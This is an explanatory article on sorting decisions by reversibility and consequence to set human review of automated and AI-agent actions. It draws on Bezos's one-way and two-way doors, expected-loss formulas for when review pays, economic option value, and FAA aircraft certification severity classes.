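# Sorting decisions by reversibility and consequence in aviation, finance and AI-assisted management

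## What it means to sort decisions by reversibility and consequence

Sorting decisions by reversibility and consequence is a method for deciding how much an organisation lets a machine do alone. It depends on how bad a wrong decision would be and whether anyone could undo it in time. Aircraft designers and banks have used versions of it for decades. Companies now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as answer questions. Automation here means that a device or system independently does a job that a human used to do. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the design standard published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives a similar definition.

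A kettle company is deciding whether to refund a customer $20 for a broken kettle, and its board is considering whether to close the plant that makes the kettles. A mistaken refund loses the company $20, which it can ask for back or forget about. If closing the plant turns out to be a mistake, several hundred people will have lost their jobs, and once the company has sold the machines and the staff have moved away, reopening will mean starting a new plant almost from nothing.

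Now suppose the company has one procedure for both. If it gives every refund a small fraction of the care due to a closure, say ten minutes of a manager's time, then 5,000 requests a day (an invented but plausible number) will take about 830 hours, the full working day of more than a hundred managers. Those managers will also soon start approving requests without reading them. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, warns that sending every action by an AI agent to a human leads to rubber-stamping, while sending none leaves the agent's autonomy without bounds. If the company instead closes plants the way it grants refunds, in a second and from a few fields on a form, the danger is obvious.

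### The terms

Consequence is the size of the harm if a decision is wrong, before any recovery. Reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can undo the decision's effects for everyone affected, and how much money and effort that takes. A bank that wires a million dollars to the wrong account and gets it back by the next afternoon has made an error with a large consequence and good reversibility.

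*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), an MIT CISR briefing based on interviews with executives at nine companies, combines reversibility and consequence into a single "risk", in which low-risk decisions do little damage and are reversible, while high-risk decisions do a lot and are often harder to reverse. This simplification is often accurate, but *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) gives two cases it doesn't fit. A high-stakes order is easy to reverse if the buyer can still cancel it, while a public post under a user's name may matter little but can't be fully undone once people have read it.

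A tier is a class of decisions that all get the same degree of automation and human control. Within a tier, a person can be involved in two main ways. Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", a person must agree before the action takes effect. Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. An organisation can also set a hard limit, which the system enforces and which neither the person nor the program making the decision can override. For example, a hard limit can prevent a refund assistant from paying out more than $50, whatever the customer writes.

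Requiring approval for an action, such as a manager's signature on a wire transfer, does not make the action easier to undo. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action and the approval requirement as a design choice. An organisation can, however, replace an action with a more reversible one. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, the agent writes a pending case note, which a caseworker can amend before submission, instead of filing a final record that only a formal cancellation or an appeal would undo.

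An agent also has to get approval before it commits an irreversible act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking afterwards as "notification rather than control".

Supervision depends on the time to intervene, which runs from a wrong action to the point after which nobody can undo its harm. Engineers who run industrial plants use a closely related idea. The industry association EEMUA defines *Process Safety Time* as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Its *Operator Response Time* is the shorter period between the alarm and the moment when someone must act. If the harm becomes permanent ten minutes after the failure and the alarm sounds at minute seven, the operator has at most three minutes, and less if the remedy takes time to work.

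In office software, a chance to cancel an action helps only if the user learns of the action in time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that for medium-risk actions the agent notify the user, who can read the notice whenever convenient but has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. A user who reads the notice later than that cannot stop the action, which does not matter if the agent only saved a draft but matters a good deal if it sent the e-mail.

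Some decisions leave almost no time for human review. Axios reported a military example from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025). Altman had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or that it should not intercept incoming missiles, where speed is essential. Between these cases he placed a plane on its way to bomb South Korea, with no time to involve a human. Shooting down the plane is grave and irreversible, which is a reason to reserve the decision for people. But waiting for a person is also a decision, and if the plane drops its bombs, the result may be just as permanent.

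### Three things "reversible" can mean

A "reversible" decision can mean that someone can change the record, that someone can recover the money, or that the affected person can get back to where they were. Often one of these is possible without the others, so the word alone doesn't make clear which one a speaker means. Suppose a company's personnel system wrongly ends a worker's contract on a Friday. On Monday an administrator restores the record by resetting one field, and payroll sends the missing wages. But over the weekend a landlord checked the worker's employment, found none and gave the flat to someone else. The company can't undo that in its own systems.

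The academic literature helps with the last and hardest meaning. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on three variables: how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether a substitute can replace what was lost. Whether a substitute will do depends on what people value. Another flat of the same size and rent can replace a lost one for a tenant who cares only about function, but not for a tenant who cares about that particular flat because it is next door to a parent who needs help. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that a remedy may exist and still fall short, and that outsiders may never know whether it was enough.

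The effects of a decision also depend on who bears them. A wrong $200 debit that the bank returns after five days is a nuisance to one household but leaves another with a bounced rent payment and a late fee, even though the bank's records look identical in both cases.

Schemes for AI agents tend to focus on whether the record can be restored. Safin and Balta tie reversibility to how the software tool works and the practical cost of rolling an action back. Bahidika suggests that companies estimate it by whether an automatic rollback exists, how long reversal remains feasible and whether outsiders can observe the action. These measures are sensible, partly because a company can apply them without asking anyone. For the same reason, a company using them could rate the Friday dismissal as highly reversible. The definition above does not allow that rating, because it requires a decision to be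 reversible "for everyone it affects".

### Bezos's two kinds of door

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, gave a well-known business version of the idea in the company's letter to shareholders for 2015. He divided decisions into two types. Type 1 decisions are consequential and irreversible, or nearly so. He compared them to one-way doors, because someone who walks through and dislikes the other side cannot come back, and he wanted people to make them slowly, with a lot of deliberation and consultation. Type 2 decisions are two-way doors, meaning they can be reversed. He wrote that most decisions are of this kind and that "high judgment individuals or small groups" should make them quickly.

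Bezos attached two warnings. In the body of the letter, he described how growing organisations come to use the heavy Type 1 process for most decisions, including many that they could easily reverse, and become slow, timid and less inventive. In a footnote, he covered the opposite mistake of using a light process for irreversible decisions. He called it "less interesting" because companies that make a habit of it fail before they get large, though he conceded that there was some survivorship bias in this. That emphasis suits a letter about keeping a large company inventive, but the second warning probably matters more to anyone who hands decisions to machines. Bezos gave no data for either warning and relied on his own judgement from experience.

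Bezos repeated the distinction in Amazon's letter for 2016, under the heading of high-velocity decision making, and advised people to decide with around 70% of the information they would like. He argued that being wrong may do less harm than people think if the company is good at correcting course. His successor, Andy Jassy, still used the idea in the letter for 2024, writing that the vast majority of decisions are two-way doors.

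All this concerns how fast people should decide. Bezos discusses machine learning in a different part of the letter for 2016, including its use in demand forecasting and fraud detection, but he never connected it with the doors. Extending his rule to automated decisions removes two conditions that he could take for granted.

A manager who makes a poor Type 2, or reversible, decision usually sees the result and can undo it, whereas a program that issues a wrong refund carries on with the next request. Scale can also make reversible actions hard to undo. A single mistaken $20 refund is trivial to reverse, but 40,000 of them to 40,000 strangers are not, even though each looked reversible on its own. Bahidika calls the general problem "tier laundering", in which actions that each belong in a low tier add up to an outcome that belongs in a higher one.

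Whether a decision is reversible can also depend on whom it affects. Bezos's test is whether "you" can get back to where you were, and "you" means the company. Amazon can reverse a reorganisation the next year, but an employee who lost a job in it may not be able to get back to where they were.

### The simple rule

Together, these ideas give a three-tier rule. Machines make minor, reversible decisions automatically. A person reviews the decisions in between, through prior approval or supervision. People make the grave, irreversible decisions, with the machine at most supplying information.

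A similar approach is now standard advice for AI agents. AWS tells its customers to sort agent actions into those the agent takes alone, those it takes while notifying an operator, and those that need explicit approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses the same three categories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, because nobody can approve every step of a long chain of actions. It does not set a number of tiers. Governments have also adopted the idea, including Canada's, which assigns impact levels to automated decisions.

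The agreement is thinner than it looks. Much depends on whether the top tier holds decisions that are grave *and* irreversible or grave *or* irreversible. The simple rule uses "and", as does Bezos's definition of Type 1. AWS uses "or". The two versions treat the mixed cases differently:

| Decision | Consequence | Undoing it | Simple rule | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a kettle | minor | easy | automate | agent acts alone |
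| Public post under a user's name | minor | hard | review | explicit approval |
| Large order, still cancellable | grave | easy | review | explicit approval |
| Plant closure | grave | hard | people decide | explicit approval |

The last row also doesn't show that approving a plant closure proposed by a machine is a smaller task than deciding whether to close the plant. A person who sees only finished proposals may never consider the alternatives.

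Published schemes differ on which tier an action belongs in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) requires fresh approval from the owner for all payments, as well as for deletions and external messages. Bahidika lets an agent pay a scheduled bill and merely notify the user. Even within Bahidika's paper, the treatment of refunds varies. One scenario gives an assistant authority to issue small refunds and describes a wrong one as modest and reversible, but the table of default tiers requires explicit approval for issuing a refund. The difference is presumably due to the amount, which would mean that the label "refund" is not enough to choose a tier.

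There is a little evidence on how consistently people can sort decisions this way. Bahidika applied a four-tier version, with a top tier of forbidden actions, to 177 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. When the judgments of the database's three annotators were translated into tiers, their agreement was between 0.58 and 0.77 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent but well short of perfect. The outcome of each incident was also already known, and sorting a decision before anything has happened is likely to be harder.

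The rule also leaves out how likely the software is to be wrong. Two decisions with the same consequence and reversibility land in the same tier even if the software errs once in ten cases on one and once in a million on the other. Weighing the cost of a review against the loss it is expected to prevent would account for that likelihood. Some of the guidance does so indirectly. The Singapore Consensus would let organisations relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Sebastian and colleagues use "ambiguity", meaning how clearly the data settle the answer, as their second dimension, and they allow agents to handle costly but well-defined decisions within guardrails. One New Zealand, a telecommunications company they describe, lets agents act for customers in some cases, under a constraint that the company must never get a customer's price wrong. The briefing reports no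 error rates, so it does not show whether the company chose this limit well.

### Why aviation and finance

Aviation and finance are good places to test the rule. Both have been heavily automated under regulators for a long time, so schemes that looked sound on paper have had the chance to fail, and investigators have publicly documented many of the failures. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, found that automation in safety-critical fields had improved reliability and safety overall, but had also introduced a new class of failures and made risk harder to assess.

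Aviation and finance also differ in how reversible and how consequential their errors are. In flight, a wrong command can turn fatal within seconds and nobody can reverse a crash, so most protection has to come before or during the act. In finance, a good deal of the harm begins as a wrong payment or order, and institutions can delay, cancel or claw back some of these at a cost. Both industries have a fairly settled way of counting harm, in deaths and injuries or in money, whereas the kettle company's board has no such unit for the harm to a town that loses its main employer.

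## When human review is worth its cost

An organisation that can put a figure on harm can calculate whether a person should check a decision, without relying on labels such as "minor" and "grave". *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), which concerns prediction programs that can pay for an expert's answer, states that asking the expert lowers the expected cost if it cuts the expected loss by more than the expert's fee. In applying this to human review of a machine's decisions, the main task is estimating how much loss the reviewer actually prevents.

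### The condition, step by step

Suppose a machine is about to carry out a decision. Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong, and L the loss if it is wrong and nobody does anything about it. Without recovery, the company would lose p × L on average.

Let d be the chance that someone finds an unreviewed error while its harm can still be undone, and r the share of the loss that the company then recovers, after recovery costs. On average the company recovers d × r of the loss, so the expected loss without review is p × L × (1 − d × r).

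Now put a reviewer in front of the machine. The reviewer catches a share e of the errors before they do harm, and the rest go through and cost what they would have cost anyway. Review therefore saves a share e of the expected loss. If each review costs c, including the reviewer's time and the cost of the delay, it pays when

**p × e × L × (1 − d × r) > c**

L is the consequence, and d × r represents reversibility, or at least the part of it that is measurable in money. The simple three-tier rule leaves out p, e and c.

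The derivation assumes that errors the reviewer misses are as easy to find later as any others. That's probably optimistic, since those errors are likely to be subtle, and people may look less hard at a payment that somebody has already approved. The derivation also assumes that the reviewer never stops a correct action. Real reviewers sometimes do, and c should include the cost. If a reviewer wrongly blocks one good payment in a hundred, and each blocked payment costs $200 in late fees and annoyed suppliers, that adds about $2 to the cost of every review.

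### Chow's rule and fallible reviewers

If the reviewer is perfect (e = 1) and the company can never recover anything (d × r = 0), the condition becomes p × L > c, or p > c/L. Chow (1970) derived this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for pattern recognition systems, which sort inputs into classes and can "reject" an input instead of guessing. If a mistake costs $100 and a check costs $5, the system should send a reviewer every case it has more than a 5% chance of getting wrong.

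Chow treated all errors as equally serious. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) sets out the general version, in which the machine abstains whenever the expected loss on a case exceeds the loss assigned to rejecting it. Chow also found that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. With a threshold of 5%, the machine would have got about five of the hundred rejected cases closest to the threshold wrong. A lower threshold would send the reviewer more cases, but the machine would have made fewer errors in each extra hundred.

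DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same rule to AI agents. An agent should hand a decision to a human when its chance of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to handing a case over, which works if the recipient is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption for AI agents that can pass a task to a more senior agent. At the end of a task, the junior agent should pass it up if its own chance of being right is below q minus the handover cost divided by the loss from a mistake, where q is the senior agent's chance of being right. With the $100 mistake and the $5 check, the junior agent should pass up tasks when its chance of being right is below 95% if the senior agent is always right, or below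 75% if the senior agent is right 80% of the time. The threshold is higher earlier in a task, because passing it up also saves the cost of the junior agent's remaining steps.

A reviewer may also be good at some cases and useless at others. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied pairs of classifiers in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, where the first can hand a case to a second that costs more to run. They proved that the first should do so when the second's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of the handover. The first classifier's confidence is enough to decide this if the second is equally reliable on every case. It can mislead if the second is a specialist, or if some cases are so noisy that nobody can get them right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) likewise makes the cost of a handover depend on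 what the expert would say about that case.

A program that decides refunds for broken kettles will have the lowest confidence in cases where the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell whether the kettle is broken. A common design would send exactly those cases to a manager. The manager can't tell either, so e is close to zero for them, however good the manager is in general. The company would do better to ask the customer for another photograph.

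### A refund and a wire transfer

The following figures are invented, but they are of a plausible size.

| | Refund | Wire transfer | Wire transfer, weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, p | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of errors caught, e | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Loss, L | $40 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Chance of finding the error in time, d | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of loss then recovered, r | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
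| **Saving per review** | **$0.11** | **$157.50** | **$11.25** |
| **Cost per review, c** | **$3** | **$15** | **$15** |

The refund program loses an average of 80 cents per refund to errors before recovery. The company recovers 81% of that, which leaves a loss of about 15 cents, and a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors saves about 11 cents per refund. At 5,000 refunds a day, the company would spend $15,000 a day on review to save about $530.

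The wire transfer goes wrong far less often, but the average loss is $250 per transfer, and the company recovers only a tenth of it. Review saves $157.50 and costs $15. If the reviewer catches only 5% of the errors, the saving falls to $11.25, which is less than the review costs. To break even, the reviewer must catch one error in 15. That may be hard, because a reviewer of these transfers sees 999 good ones for every bad one, and anyone would struggle to keep looking closely. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), shallow review becomes the rational response when the consequence of a missed defect feels remote, even for people who mean to be careful. So e tends to be lowest where p is low, and a company that assumes a fixed e will overestimate how well its reviewers catch the rare errors it most wants them to catch.

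*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also points out that the amount of human judgement available doesn't grow when machines produce more. This makes unnecessary reviews more expensive than they look. If the manager who checks wire transfers also has to check refunds, and the volume of refunds lowers the catch rate on transfers from 70% to 5%, the company loses $146.25 on every transfer on top of the $3 it wastes on every refund.

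Reversibility matters less in these two cases than the simple rule suggests, because L differs between them by a factor of more than 6,000, and recovery doesn't reduce the loss by nearly that much unless it is almost complete. If the company could never recover a wrong refund, review would save 56 cents, still well short of its $3 cost. The company would have to recover more than 91% of the loss on wrong transfers, on average, before it could stop reviewing them. In cases between these two, reversibility determines whether review is worth its cost. For a $1,000 refund with the same error and catch rates, review saves $14 if the money can't be recovered, but only $2.66, less than the $3 it costs, if the company recovers 81% of it.

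The company can also reduce the loss in other ways. With a hard limit of $10,000 per transfer, the saving from review falls to $6.30, and the company can do without review as long as the program can't split a large transfer into many small ones. Supervision, in which a person watches the transfers go out, raises d, the chance of finding an error in time. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 would save $20 per transfer, much less than prior approval saves, because the company gets back only a fifth of the money when it finds an error in time.

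So far this section has treated decisions as independent, which implies that a company should review either all decisions of a given kind or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how errors spread when an agent builds on its own earlier actions, some of them unchecked. The harm from each unreviewed action then rises with the share of actions that go unreviewed. If the harm per action, before any errors spread, is a third of the review cost, and errors spread at the rate the paper assumes, a company minimizes its total cost by reviewing 22% of actions. That percentage depends entirely on the assumed rate. Still, the model supports partial review of actions that wouldn't individually justify it, for example when an agent writes customer records that it will later rely on.

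### The value of waiting

Prior approval makes an organisation wait, and economists have a well-developed theory of when waiting is worthwhile. The theory goes back to two papers on irreversible development. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) dealt with the environment in general, while *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

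Fisher (1997) gives the argument in its simplest form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner can develop a piece of land now, which is irreversible, or preserve it now and choose again later. Before the second choice, the planner learns how much the land will be worth if developed and if preserved. Only a planner who has waited can use that knowledge to decide whether to develop.

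Suppose a project has a 0.6 probability of earning 100 and a 0.4 probability of losing 120. Starting now is worth 60 − 48 = 12 on average, so a company that looks only at the average will go ahead. If it can wait, at a cost of 5, and learn the outcome first, it will start only in the good case. Waiting is therefore worth 60 − 5 = 55 on average.

The gain from learning, before the cost of waiting, is 60 − 12 = 48. Fisher writes the general formula as E[max] − max[E], which is the average result of choosing after the information arrives minus the best average result of choosing before it. This gain can't be negative, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned this into the rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. Henry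 showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices too often. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had done this.

Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment under uncertainty made the idea familiar in business economics. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a set price. The firm uses up the option when it builds. Fisher argues that this option value and the environmental one are the same quantity, because the right to postpone has value only if the firm learns in the meantime.

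This changes if the company can undo a bad start. Let u be the total cost of doing so, including whatever the project loses before it stops. Starting now is then worth 60 − 0.4 × u, compared with 55 for waiting, so the company should start now if u is below 12.5 and wait otherwise. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* finds that uncertainty has no effect on the timing of an investment when getting out costs nothing.

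The condition for review also applies to waiting for news. Suppose the chance of error is 0.4, the loss L is 120, the news is as good as a perfect reviewer, and waiting causes a loss of 5. If u = L × (1 − d × r) is the loss that remains after recovery, review is worthwhile when 0.4 × u is more than 5, or u is more than 12.5. A reviewer is one way to get information before committing, and the value of that information depends on how much of the mistake would be permanent.

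According to the OECD, the case for delaying a decision depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Approval procedures often fail to provide the last of these. If a proposal sits in a director's inbox for three days and the director then signs it after reading only the title, the company has lost three days and learned nothing. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land, but often waiting alone doesn't produce it. A company will learn more about whether customers like a new kettle from a small trial it can call off than from a long review. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period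 to another.

### When nobody knows the error rate

The formula depends on the probability p, which is usually a guess. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing the probabilities exactly is "impossible in practice" and that the costs are usually unknown too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes gave better results in a test on remote-sensing images.

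A rough estimate of the error rate can be enough, because a company only has to know whether the rate is above or below the threshold at which review is worth its cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule: if the machine may act alone above 80% confidence, it doesn't matter whether its confidence is 88% or 96%. In the refund example, review would be worth its cost only if more than 56% of refunds were wrong, and any company would notice an error rate that high. For the wire transfer, the threshold is about one error in 10,500. The assumed rate of one in 1,000 is about ten times higher, so review would be worthwhile even if that estimate were several times too high. To justify ending review, a bank would need to see about 31,500 transfers in a row without an error, which by a standard statistical rule of thumb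 would make it 95% confident that the rate was below the threshold. That record might no longer apply after a software update.

AI agents could in principle estimate p for each decision themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight language models do this, using records of people's actual decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and films. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it handed decisions over, then compared that estimate with its real accuracy. The model was overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

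The models also differed widely in how sure they had to be before they acted. One acted more often than not once its accuracy passed about 53%, while others mostly handed the decision over even when they were nearly certain to be right. The researchers then told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a handover. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, this raised the share of correct decisions about when to hand over only from 62% to 64%, though it reached 79% when the model could reason at length. After training on worked examples of the calculation, the same model got essentially every case right when it was given the accuracy figure, and about 84% right when it wasn't. Stronger models may well do better, but it is plausible that the calculation is easy to teach and that estimating the accuracy is harder.

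A cruder rule, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, avoids some of this. An agent asks a human if its confidence is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost is over a budget. This wastes time when it sends a $2 purchase to a human because the shop doesn't take returns. But the last two conditions still trigger a review when the agent is wrongly sure of itself. The formula multiplies its terms together, so an estimate of p that is a hundred times too low cancels a loss that is a hundred times larger.

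### Ruin, other people's losses and costly delay

Expected loss is an average, so it suits a company that makes the same kind of bet many times and survives the bad ones. Consider a company worth $300 million whose software makes 20,000 decisions a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an error that wipes out the company. The expected loss is $300 per decision, so a $400 review would cost more than it saves on average, even if it caught every error. But without review, the company has an 18% chance of being wiped out within ten years. An investor with shares in a hundred such companies might accept that risk, but the people who work at this one probably wouldn't.

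One answer is to set a ceiling on the risk regardless of what the formula gives, as aircraft certification does with the probability of catastrophic failures. Franc and colleagues analysed a related approach for when the cost of an error and the cost of a review have no common unit. An organisation can fix the highest average loss it will tolerate on the decisions the machine takes alone, or it can fix the share of decisions the machine must handle, which determines how many go to people. They proved that both lead to the same strategy as Chow's cost model, which is to rank the cases by expected loss and hand over those above a cut-off. So the kettle company's board could give its managers the worst 300 cases a day without putting a dollar value on a town's largest employer, though it would still have to decide which cases are worse than others.

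Ruin also shifts losses onto other people. If the error in the example does $2 billion of damage, the company can lose only the $300 million it has, and its customers, creditors and neighbours bear the rest. Losses often shift in the same way on a small scale. Suppose a personnel system wrongly ends one contract in 200. Each mistake costs the company $500, and it costs the worker $8,000 because a landlord gives the flat to someone else. A reviewer costs $20 per case and catches 70% of the mistakes. Leaving recovery aside, if L includes only the company's loss, the reviewer saves $1.75 per case, so the company won't hire one. If L also includes the worker's loss, the reviewer saves $29.75 per case, which is more than the review costs.

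American negligence law has a similar formula that includes the victim's losses. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947, people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident times the harm it would do. But the total doesn't show who bears the losses. A system that saves each of 10,000 customers a dollar and costs one of them $8,000 produces a net gain, but whether that is acceptable is a question of fairness that estimates of probability or loss can't settle.

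Finally, c includes the cost of delay, and the harm from delay can be permanent too. The OECD notes that irreversible effects may lie on both sides of a decision. Suppose a security program detects a possible intruder on a company's server and proposes to disconnect it. The alarm is right 30% of the time. Disconnecting the server by mistake costs $2,000 in lost orders, so a reviewer who catches 70% of the false alarms would save an average of $980 per alarm. But the review takes half an hour, and a real intruder has a 50% chance of copying the customer records in that time, which would do $400,000 of irreversible harm. Waiting therefore costs $60,000 on average. The program should disconnect the server at once, and the reviewer should check the alarm afterwards and reconnect the server if the alarm was false.

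## How aircraft certification rates consequence

Before airlines can fly a new type of airliner in the United States, its manufacturer has to show the FAA that dangerous failures are rare enough. The manufacturer first rates how much harm a failure would do, then derives the permitted probability from that rating. This limits the risk without assigning a monetary value to anyone's life. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA advisory circular, describes this method as one acceptable way to comply with the regulations, and manufacturers may propose others.

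### From functions to severity classes

Engineers start by listing what the airplane and its systems do, such as slowing the plane after landing or showing the pilots their altitude. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped and what would happen if it worked incorrectly. The answers can differ a lot. Pilots notice when an altimeter goes blank and look at another one, but they may fly into a hill if it reads 3,000 feet too high.

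The functional hazard assessment comes early, when engineers can still change the design. It lists failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures. The engineers class each condition by its effect, allowing for the phase of flight and bad weather. They also look at combinations, because several minor failures at once can have a catastrophic effect.

| Class | Airplane | Passengers and others | Flight crew | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
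|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | none | inconvenience | none | no requirement |
| Minor | slight loss of safety margin | discomfort | slightly more work | "probable": about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | significant loss | distress, possibly injuries | significantly more work, or discomfort | "remote": about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | large loss | serious or fatal injuries to a few | too overloaded to rely on | "extremely remote": about 10⁻⁷ or less |
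| Catastrophic | usually destroyed | two or more deaths | death or incapacity | "extremely improbable": about 10⁻⁹ or less |

From minor upwards, the permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 at each step. In terms of expected loss, this is equivalent to treating each class as 100 times as bad as the one below it, though the FAA makes no such claim.

More severe failure conditions also require more proof. For a minor condition, an engineer's appraisal of the design and installation is usually enough, without a probability calculation. A major one may need only a good service record on similar airplanes. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally require a detailed quantitative analysis. Manufacturers therefore spend most of their effort on the failures that could kill people, in line with the three-tier rule.

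### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ is one event in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. It came from a rough estimate, which the FAA explains in an appendix. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft system design caused a tenth of these, and concluded that all such causes together should produce fewer than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

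The regulators found it impractical to check this total by adding up the probabilities of every catastrophic failure condition on an airplane. They assumed that there were no more than a hundred such conditions and divided the total of 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave each a limit of 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982.

How strict a limit per flight hour is depends on how many hours the fleet flies. Suppose 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours. A single catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of ever occurring. With a hundred such conditions, the expected number of crashes would be 7.5. The FAA says that the figures are not accident-rate goals and that it has kept them because safety in service has been acceptable. It also warns that failure data for components are seldom precise, and it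 can accept a calculated value up to three times the catastrophic limit. An airplane that meets the limit can still fail certification if experience shows that the failure occurs.

### Single failures and hidden failures

The regulation requires a catastrophic failure condition to have a low probability, and it also forbids any single failure from causing one. Engineers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and design the airplane to survive. If one cause, such as a fire or a shared power supply, could disable two components together, they count as one failure. However, manufacturers can leave out failures so implausible that any experienced person would rule them out, though the FAA does not let them use a probability calculation to claim this. They also need not assume that a single failure coincides with extremely remote weather or operating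 conditions. Separate rules cover a few cases, such as an engine rotor that bursts out of its casing.

The ban protects against badly wrong probability estimates. A manufacturer that mistakenly believes a part fails once in a trillion hours still has to provide a backup.

A backup can fail without anyone noticing. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser, the device that directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow the plane on the runway. After a short circuit, the reverser deployed in flight, and the crash killed 223 people. The FAA's 2022 rule proposal, *System Safety Assessments*, gives this accident as an example of what the existing regulations did not prevent.

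The final rule, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures where practical and otherwise to keep them from lasting long. It is stricter where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that:

- adding further protection is impractical;
- once one failure is present, the chance of the catastrophe is still "remote", or about 10⁻⁵ per hour at most;
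- the hidden failures that could combine with any given second failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

The older limit on the average still applies, so the more likely the hidden failure is, the rarer the second failure must be. If the hidden failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second can happen at most once in a million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the second happens once in 100,000 hours, the hidden failure can have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

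The new limits matter because a fleet's average risk can be acceptable while a few of its airplanes are very dangerous. Suppose a hidden fault is present on one airplane in ten, and the second failure happens once in 100 million hours. The average is again 10⁻⁹, which would have met the catastrophic limit, but a tenth of the fleet is flying without its backup. The 1-in-1,000 limit rules this out.

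### Why software gets a level of rigour

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by running many valves and counting the failures. This doesn't work for software, which doesn't wear out. A program with a mistake fails whenever the inputs that trigger the mistake occur, and if anyone knew which inputs those were, they would fix the program. A second computer running the same program doesn't help, because it will make the same mistake at the same moment.

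Testing can't establish a rate of 10⁻⁹ either. By the rule of thumb used earlier for wire transfers, it would take about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and looks at how carefully the developers worked, with more rigour for more severe failures. For software it recognises DO-178, a standard from the industry body RTCA. The current version, DO-178C (2011), has five levels:

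| Level | Worst failure condition the software could cause | Objectives to meet | Required test coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | every condition shown to affect the result on its own |
| B | hazardous | 69 | every decision tested both ways |
| C | major | 62 | every statement run |
| D | minor | 26 | none |
| E | no safety effect | 0 | none |

The objectives include tracing each piece of code to a requirement. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must check more of the work.

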